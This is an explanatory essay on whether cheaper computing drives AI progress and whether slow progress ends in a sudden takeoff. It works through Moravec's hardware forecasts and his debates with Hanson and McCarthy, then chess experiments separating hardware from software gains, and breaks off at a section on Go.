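# Does growing computing power accelerate AI progress, and does slow early progress end in a sudden takeoff?

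## The two claims, and four ways slow progress can turn fast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as recognising a face, playing chess or writing software. These programs need a lot of calculation, which has been getting cheaper for more than a century. Researchers have long asked how much of AI's progress comes from cheaper calculation, and whether that progress will stay gradual. Two claims come up often in their answers.

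The first claim is that AI improves as fast as researchers get more computing power, so faster hardware growth speeds up progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The second claim is that AI will look clumsy for a long time and then improve very quickly.

People often hold both claims, but neither implies the other. Suppose a program gains ten points on a test each time its computer doubles in speed, which happens every two years. Hardware then completely determines the pace of progress, but the score rises by a steady five points a year for decades, without a leap. Or suppose nobody buys a new computer, but a researcher finds a method that needs a thousandth of the calculation. Progress then leaps without any change in hardware.

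Something like a mild version of the second case may have happened in 2026. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that the test scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster build-up of computing power for training did not cause this. Computing power may well have kept growing at its old pace, though, so the finding only partly separates the two claims. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

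### What grows, and how to measure it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Training is the stage in which a system adjusts itself to examples. For modern systems, researchers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, and a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Older writing uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second, for speed.

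Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the compute spent on training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and one estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor at 6. Even at 3, better methods account for close to half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which counts against any version of the first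 claim in which hardware alone drives progress.

Performance is harder to put on a scale. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The statistics behind such an index come from exam design. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a similar index for mathematics, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a × (θ − b)). θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the results, and each model's θ is then rescaled to give its score. The ECI applies the same idea to whole tests instead of single questions.

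The size of a "point" on such an index therefore depends on the assumed curve, and ten points near the bottom may not represent the same improvement as ten near the top. Scores also depend on which tests are included. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't find a clear account of how the two versions differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and more tasks that a system carries out step by step on its own.

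If each doubling of effective compute adds k points to a score, and effective compute doubles n times a year, the score rises by k × n points a year. Tenfold yearly growth means n is about 3.3. Real scores may not follow so simple a rule, but it shows that the first claim, "growing hardware speeds progress up", is ambiguous. If hardware keeps doubling at a steady rate, n stays the same, so progress is faster than it would be with no new hardware but no faster this year than last. Progress accelerates only if k or n rises.

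### Steady doubling, acceleration and discontinuity

A second common measure of performance is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An imaginary system whose time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months would reach 4 minutes after one year, 16 after two, 64 after three, 256 (a little over 4 hours) after four, and 1,024 (about 17 hours) after five. Someone who gave up on the system in its second year could return at the end of the fifth and find it completing tasks that take a skilled person about two working days. The fifth year adds 768 minutes, about three times as much as the first four years combined.

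The system in that story doubled twice a year throughout, without speeding up. Its progress is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height. Steady doubling is enough to make a technology look clumsy for years and then suddenly useful.

Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate. If the same system had started doubling every three months at the end of its third year, it would have reached 17 hours after four years instead of five, and the line on the logarithmic chart would bend upwards. *METR Time Horizons* gives a real example. METR's original series doubled about every seven months, but for models from 2024 and 2025 the doubling time was about three and a half months. The series uses coding tasks, which AI companies concentrate on, so the change could partly reflect METR's choice of tasks. However, the ECI also shows a speed-up of similar size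 starting in early 2024.

A flexible enough curve can fit any data, including noise, so to check whether progress had really sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to the early part of a record and scored each on how well it predicted the next six months. It ran this test on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. On the fourth, a set of programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare. Several curves did almost as well as the best one, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up also focus heavily on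 mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

A discontinuity is a single step worth many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological change as a guide to AI, measures discontinuities in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the size of the step by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600, and five years later it stands at 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large.

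This standard is demanding for a fast-growing technology. Ten years of progress for the imaginary system above is 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. To count as a discontinuity, it would have to jump from one minute to more than eight working years in one step. A field can therefore accelerate enough to disrupt everyone's plans without a discontinuity.

The same goes for a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates this with world economic output over the last 10,000 years. The record fits one smooth curve whose growth rate keeps rising, yet on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden. The essay calls such a trend "continuous, but fast".

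### Four mechanisms

At least four processes can produce a long period of slow progress followed by rapid progress. They leave different evidence, and only some of them involve actual acceleration.

The simplest way is threshold crossing, in which steady growth reaches a level that people notice. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an example from outside AI, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Measured by crossing speed, that was more than a century of progress at once. But aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, and none of this affected the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The evidence for threshold crossing is a finer, underlying measure that stays on its earlier trend through the date of the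 jump. Someone tracking that measure could have predicted the jump. In the terms above, k and n don't change, and there is no acceleration.

With released compute, a field that has long gone without computing power available elsewhere finally gets it. The standard example is Moravec's account of AI research between 1960 and 1990, when he says its programs ran at about 1 MIPS while computers in general improved enormously. Testing for this requires a record of the compute the field actually used, flat at first and then rising, with performance following. It is hard to decide whose compute to count. In an exchange that followed Moravec's article, Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whether progress depends on the median researcher's computer or the largest one available to anybody. Hanson pointed out that if it depends on the median, a field could advance by giving supercomputers to a few researchers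 and firing the rest. The acceleration from released compute is real, because n rises from almost nothing, but it lasts only until the field has caught up with what its budget can buy. After that, the field advances at the ordinary pace of hardware again. A hardware overhang, a stock of computers large enough to run many powerful AI systems as soon as the software for one exists, would release compute in a similar way.

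The third mechanism is minimum scale, where a known method starts to work only above some amount of compute. Nuclear explosives are the usual comparison, since a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass of material. Grace records that explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 times in 1945. The comparison is imperfect because the physics was new and spending had also risen sharply. The evidence can be cleaner in AI, where researchers can run one method at many sizes with everything else held fixed, and see whether it fails at small sizes and succeeds at large ones. If a more sensitive score shows the small versions already improving steadily, the mechanism is threshold crossing instead. Where minimum scale is real, k jumps for that task at that size. Progress on the task accelerates, but progress in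 AI as a whole need not, because different tasks may have different minimum sizes and the jumps may average out to a smooth climb.

In the fourth mechanism, research feedback, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Better systems help researchers find better methods, so algorithmic efficiency grows faster and n rises, which is acceleration by definition. It is the only one of the four mechanisms that could keep feeding itself. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the feedback is strong enough, growth becomes hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If one doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years. No physical process can do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect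 frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before then, though they say nobody knows where. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives AI-assisted research as its example of how progress could "accelerate dramatically" by 2030, but also treats a slowdown or a continuation of current rates as plausible.

Evidence for research feedback has to come largely from inside the laboratories. It would consist of faster progress than before, too little extra compute or staff to explain the speedup, and a record of what the AI systems contributed. Most of this information is confidential, as the redactions in METR's report show.

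The mechanisms can also work together. Released compute may push a method past its minimum scale, and the improvement may then cross a threshold that the public notices. An advance that looks sudden can therefore have several causes, which are rarely possible to separate using one chart of the final result.

### The cases, and the bias in choosing them

The cases that follow are robot vision, chess, Go, image recognition, language models, self-driving cars, the growth of AI computing since 2012, software agents, and AI research at Anthropic. Most are here because people cite them as leaps or as signs that one is coming. Self-driving cars are here because many people expected a leap that did not arrive on schedule.

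Famous examples of technological progress are a biased sample, because most are famous for a sudden leap. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested discontinuities, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs, and it describes the resulting set as heavily skewed towards large jumps. Grace reports that 32% of 38 trends contained at least one clear discontinuity of a hundred years or more. She treats that share as an upper limit on how often an arbitrary technology would show one. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuity.

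The choice of measure also introduces bias. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was an enormous leap for a 140-character message, which had until then spent more than a week on a ship. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for single product features, such as ship size, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A narrow AI test is like a single product feature, so a leap on one test is weaker evidence than a leap on a broad index.

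Nine cases chosen this way can show that a mechanism occurs and what it looks like, but not how likely the next clumsy technology is to take off, because the list leaves out most technologies that stayed clumsy.

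## Robot vision and the thirty years at one MIPS

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University, was working on a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The program followed objects from one picture to the next and judged their distance by how far they seemed to shift as the vehicle moved. Each picture took several minutes to process, and Moravec often had to run tens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower, so he couldn't reasonably try them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) blamed the computers, which he thought were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at things like seeing and hearing.

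By 1998 he had generalized this complaint into the claim that hardware determines how fast AI progresses. He supported it mainly with the history of vision programs and of the computers that AI laboratories could afford.

### A ladder of vision tasks

After thirty years of computer vision experiments, Moravec could match tasks to the computing speed they need to run in real time.

| Computer speed | Vision task | Moravec's evidence |
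|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Carefully hand-written programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, a self-driving research vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
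| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs for picking parts out of a bin, run slowly |

The first three rows describe systems that worked in real time, while the last two are partly projections. The bin-picking programs, for example, took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer, or about 36 billion instructions. A 10,000-MIPS computer would execute these in under four seconds.

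The programs also changed as the computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, hand-tuned code gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses at once, with so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. Moravec saw the same change in programs that read printed text. They relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. He took this as a sign that hardware comes first and methods follow. But because both changed together, his comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. That would require running the old programs on the new computers and the new programs on the old ones, and Moravec reports no such test.

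### From the retina to the whole brain

To estimate how much computing power a human mind needs, Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

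1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue supported this figure, but only if a world champion applies his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency.

The obvious worry is that the retina may not be typical. Anders Sandberg raised it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a set of responses that the journal published along with Moravec's replies. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, Sandberg pointed out, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would give 1 million to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg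 wrote that this made Moravec's estimate too small. On his own numbers it made it too large.)

Sandberg's other estimate was far higher. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons and assumed that each column connects to about 1% of the others and sends 100 signals a second along each connection. At one instruction per signal, that is 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He defended using volume rather than neuron count because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He also objected to counting signals, because he cared about the result of a computation rather than how much switching it took. He said his own figure might be wrong in either direction,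 since the retina might be unusually dense in computation, or its need to stay transparent might have limited how much it could compute.

These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computers double in power every year, as Moravec thought they were doing in the late 1990s, that 10,000-fold range changes the forecast by only about 13 years. But it makes the theory harder to test. If human-level hardware arrives without human-level AI, a defender can always say that the brain needs more computing power than Moravec thought.

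### Why AI's computers stayed small

Moravec argued that AI had improved much less than computers since the 1950s because AI researchers hadn't been using the better machines. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, barely enough for an insect.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) traced this to money. Defence funding after the launch of Sputnik gave AI researchers of the mid-1960s access to $10 million computers. By the 1970s, after the Vietnam War, they had to make do with $1 million machines. They used $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each time computing became ten times cheaper, researchers bought machines that cost a tenth as much. The number of research groups was also growing, which spread the money more thinly. Moravec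 put some of the blame on habit, and on a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and nobody had any reason to use a cheaper machine. From then on the computers used for AI improved along with all the others. The power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, slightly faster than doubling every year. In the same years machines began to read text and recognise speech, and robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were driving across the country.

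This is released compute, but the release was smaller than the term implies. Moravec credited the largest supercomputers of 1998 with a few million MIPS, thousands of times more than an ordinary AI program had. The field never made up the thirty years of improvement it had missed. Its computers stopped getting cheaper, so their power went from barely growing to doubling about once a year.

Even the yearly doubling may not have continued after 1998. It would have raised computing power from 500 MIPS that year to 16,000 in 2003, but Moravec (2003) put the computers in research robots at 1,000 MIPS. The 500 and 1,000 MIPS figures may not be comparable, since the first covers AI programs in general.

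The evidence that performance followed is weaker, because Moravec lists successes but gives no score that could be plotted against time. One of these successes also shows how hard it is to separate the contribution of hardware from that of software. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS computer, so faster hardware clearly helped. But a supercomputer of 1990, which Moravec rates at a billion calculations a second, could have done it in about two days. If EQP had existed in 1990 and had run on such a machine, the proof could have come six years earlier.

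Moravec compared growing computing power to water rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands fifty years before he wrote and was now reaching the foothills. He thought that, at the rate it was rising, it would cover the peaks within another fifty years.

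The flood metaphor explains sudden progress differently from the thirty-year stall. If each skill requires a certain amount of computing power, steady hardware growth can produce surprising advances as it crosses each threshold, without any acceleration. A field can escape a shortage of computers only once, but these surprises could continue, one skill after another, for as long as hardware keeps improving.

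### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson thought Moravec had left out the obvious objections. If progress depends on the largest computer available to any researcher, rather than the median one, Moravec needed to show how large that computer was from 1960 to 1990. Hanson recalled that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

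During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk already provided 20. He said other specialised machines had also taken about five years to become usable, and by then an ordinary computer offered the same power for less. His experience is good evidence that specialised machines gave researchers little advantage. It also shows that a computer's rated speed can greatly overstate the speed a researcher gets, which makes any history of "available" computing power uncertain.

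Hanson's other, more fundamental objection concerns Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computer speed limited progress there, and had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, Moravec had picked the fields where his theory was bound to work, and progress in other fields need not follow the hardware at all.

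Moravec replied that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not really answer, but repeated that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". He added that bigger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, which he hoped a commercial robot industry would supply. This reply comes close to conceding that data is an input separate from computing power.

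He did offer a small model of his intuition. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with its support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each must wait 20 doublings for computers to improve a millionfold, so they reach full AI in year 20. If their employer fires half of them and gives their computing money to the rest, each remaining researcher has twice the computing power and AI could arrive in year 19. It could arrive in year 17 with 125 researchers, and in year 14 with ten, who would each have a $10 million supercomputer a hundred times as powerful as a workstation.

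So firing 99% of the field would gain only six years, because computing power that doubles every year grows a hundredfold in less than seven. Moravec redistributed only the money for computers, but also spending the saved salaries on hardware would gain only about one more year. He also doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. He wrote that progress depends partly on luck, and that more researchers means more lottery tickets.

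Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a rule for how the number of researchers and the speed of their computers together determine the rate of discovery. In Moravec's version, hardware alone determines the date, on the assumption that discoveries keep pace. Hanson also pointed out that if adding researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough. This would deliberately create a hardware overhang. Neither man seems to have thought it would work, because experiments and ideas also take time.

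### McCarthy and the missing theory

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought theory was the bottleneck. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembered him joking that human-level AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought this attitude helped keep the computers small, since McCarthy and others taught generations of students that they didn't need faster ones.

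Moravec and McCarthy had argued about computing power since at least 1976. Moravec (1976) wrote in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that with enough power "anything will fly", even a roof shingle. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed and that computers were too slow to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He thought existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well.

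McCarthy also proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, a newer model of the laboratory's computer could fully process one large image in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it by processing one picture a night.

This is the best argument on McCarthy's side, because it separates the power needed to run a finished program from the power needed to invent one. If speed were the only obstacle, demonstrations that ran slowly should have been easy to produce. By 1998 Moravec could point to some, such as the bin-picking programs that took an hour, but they fell far short of human vision. But a researcher who waits nine hours for each picture cannot run many experiments, and Moravec had complained from the start that slow computers kept him from finding out which ideas worked. McCarthy partly accepted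 this, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" a millionfold increase in processing power.

McCarthy otherwise did not change his mind. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. On that view, a success by brute force can never be evidence against his claim. Nobody has written the program he had in mind for a 1970s computer, so the claim remains untested, and it doesn't help predict when AI will advance.

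### How the forecasts moved

Moravec's theory produces dates, and in 2004 he described how they had changed. The table gives his estimates in operations per second, where 100 trillion equals 100 million MIPS.

| When he made the forecast | Computing for a human brain | Who would have it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
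| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | The owner of a supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | The buyer of a $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

His essays from the period made even bolder predictions than he remembered. In 1976 he expected human-equivalent hardware to cost a million dollars within ten years. In the 1978 version he supposed that machines as clever as people would begin to appear in about ten years and would cost as much as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that.

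Moravec moved the date back partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. Most of that rise came from changes in method. He first counted switching operations, then extrapolated from the retina, scaling up by neuron count and later by volume. But the date moved mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to buy AI researchers a large computer. The budget he assumed falls from a few billion dollars in the first row to $1,000 in the last, a factor of more than a million.

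Moravec's nearer-term forecasts for robots slipped too. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computer power within a decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. In 1998 he expected lizard-like robots by 2010. In 2004 he described self-navigating vehicles whose computers he estimated had about the brainpower of a guppy.

Moravec's hardware forecast was more accurate. Grace (2015) converted 100 million MIPS into about 30 trillion FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. The 2015 prices were within a factor of three of the curve Moravec had drawn in the 1990s. By 2009 Moravec had become more cautious and thought the gap would take another 20 or 30 years to close, because cost reductions had slowed. Grace knew of no evidence for that slowdown.

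At Grace's price of about $3 per billion FLOP/s, $1,000 bought roughly 330 billion FLOP/s in 2015. If the compute a dollar buys has since grown by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, $1,000 buys about 29 trillion FLOP/s in 2026. At the faster rate Grace used, tenfold every four years, it buys nearly 190 trillion. These figures are extrapolations, and converting MIPS into FLOP/s is rough at best. Still, they suggest that a $1,000 computer has reached Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power at about the time he predicted.

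Reaching that threshold has not turned home computers into the humanlike robot brains Moravec described, and the problem was visible well before 2026. Grace calculated that by about 2009 an hour of brain-sized computing, on Moravec's estimate, already cost less than $100, the hourly wage of a highly paid worker. Moravec's limit of $1,000 was much lower than it had to be for the machine to be economical, since a machine at that price used 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. Anyone with a good enough program would have had reason to run it years earlier. Either matching the brain takes far more computing than Moravec thought, or the programs were missing. Both explanations count against the simple version of his theory, in which capable machines arrive when the hardware becomes cheap.

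The computers that now train the leading models are closer to the machine Moravec proposed in the 1970s, a million small processors wired together, than to the cheap home computer he was waiting for in 1998. He foresaw that training would happen separately from use, on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. But AI companies train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and one billion would buy a million of his $1,000 computers. He had thought spending on this scale unlikely. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would fund a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that too few people expected it to pay off. He said he was happy to wait because hardware improved exponentially while money bought "merely linear increases". Spending has since grown exponentially as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it accounts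 for about 70% of the growth in computing hardware for AI on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computing for about 30%.

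## Chess and Go: steady gains that looked sudden at the human level

Computer chess did not face the shortage of computing power that held back robot vision. From about 1960, companies such as IBM, AT&T and Cray lent chess programmers their best machines or built special ones, because a winning program was good advertising. Moravec therefore treated chess as the most visible exception to the thirty-year freeze he described. Chess shows how a field progressed when its computing power kept growing.

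### Forty years on a nearly straight line

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Alan Turing's first such procedure, which he had to carry out by hand, took 15 to 30 minutes per move and looked only two moves ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces the history from there. In 1957 Alex Bernstein wrote a program that could play a full game on an IBM mainframe, though Moravec says it played atrociously. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

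Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated d points below the opponent can expect to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the game points. Equal players can each expect half the points, and a player rated 400 below the opponent can expect one point in eleven games. By Moravec's figures, the best programs climbed from 800 in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 rating points a year. Over that period, the number of move sequences they could explore grew about ten-million-fold.

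The ratings in the table lie on a straight line between those two, and the calculated scores show how each program would have done against a champion rated 2,800, a level Garry Kasparov passed in 1997.

| Year | Program's rating | Expected share of points against the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 800 | 0.001% |
| 1966 | 1,263 | 0.01% |
| 1976 | 1,727 | 0.2% |
| 1986 | 2,190 | 3% |
| 1997 | 2,700 | 36% |

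The formula is only rough for gaps this wide, but it explains why people took so little notice of the progress. Thirty years of steady improvement raised the expected score from almost nothing to 3%, and another eleven years at the same pace raised it to 36%. Anyone who only asked whether a computer could beat the champion would have seen no progress for decades.

The computer's victory at chess was a threshold crossing that someone following the ratings could have predicted. The builder of Belle, a 1970s chess computer, found that each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. In the early 1980s he estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) could compete for the world title. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in May 1997, searched 14 half-moves ahead on average.

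Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess. It lost to Kasparov in 1996 after winning the first game, and it won the rematch by only 3½ to 2½. The public treated the win as a historic event, but whether passing the human level looks like a leap depends partly on who is watching. The program Chinook had consistently beaten the world's best human draughts player since 1994, and Moravec says hardly anyone noticed because the game wasn't glamorous enough.

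Ratings since 1984 come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs on standard computers and so leaves out Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump in this record, in 2008, equaled only four years of progress. The jump came when a strong new program, Rybka 3, and faster test computers entered the list at the same time.

### What faster computers bought

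Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions they examined per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase. Chess computing power grew by 38%, or 0.46 doublings, a year. In the terms introduced earlier, k × n is 73 × 0.46, or about 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 programs actually gained.

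So steady gains required exponentially more computing, because the possibilities multiply as a program looks further ahead. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four half-moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, a gain of 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times as much. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and expect progress in such fields to slow if computing stops getting cheaper.

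Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. This means that the ratings lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, not that hardware caused 88% of the progress. Software was improving over the same decades, and in a regression on computing power alone, any software gains that kept pace with hardware are counted as hardware's effect. The researchers accept part of this, since they say their estimate implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use bigger computers.

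### New programs on old computers

Chess programs are easy to run at different speeds, so researchers can separate the effects of hardware from those of software, which Moravec never did for vision. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) describes the last of three sets of experiments posted on the discussion forum LessWrong.

The earlier experiments used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. Its rating fell from 3,407 at about 140,000 MIPS to 2,831 at 68 MIPS, which is still close to Kasparov's level. A desktop computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor, available in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. With modern software, an ordinary computer could therefore have played at the champion's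 level three years before Deep Blue did. This weakens one of Moravec's arguments, because he had rated Deep Blue's special chips at 3 million MIPS and used that figure to support his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Hippke didn't run the program on a real 486, and he allowed it a gigabyte of memory, far more than such a computer would have had. The years he matched to each speed could also be off by up to two years. But the main difficulty is that modern programmers use fast computers to develop their software. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that some of the knowledge in a modern chess program comes from computers playing or observing enormous numbers of games. A 1994 computer could probably have run a champion-level program, but programmers may not have been able to develop one with the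 computers of the time.

Hippke's figures also show that a fixed program gains less and less from each doubling of speed. Doubling Stockfish's speed from 4.3 to 8.5 MIPS added 309 points, while doubling it from 70,000 to 140,000 added only 32. The nearly straight historical line must therefore be partly due to programmers replacing old programs with new ones that made better use of the computers of their day.

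Christiano proposed two matches to measure how far software has adapted to larger machines. The first measures how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one on an old computer. The second measures how much extra computing the old program needs to catch up on a new computer. If the old program needs 10,000 times more computing on the new computer, but the new program needs only 100 times less on the old computer, much of the apparent software progress consists of adapting to larger machines.

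On modern hardware, an old program called Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, so Hippke couldn't tell how far behind it was. He instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the improvement. Counting in doublings gives a similar share of 38%, because hardware contributed three and software five. These games all lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split might differ in slower ones.

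The 38% and the 88% measure different things over different periods. Thompson and colleagues also found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so software may well have mattered more after 1997. The writer gwern lists a similar experiment outside chess, on programs that solve logic problems, in which new software on old hardware beat old software on new hardware.

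### Go before and after 2006

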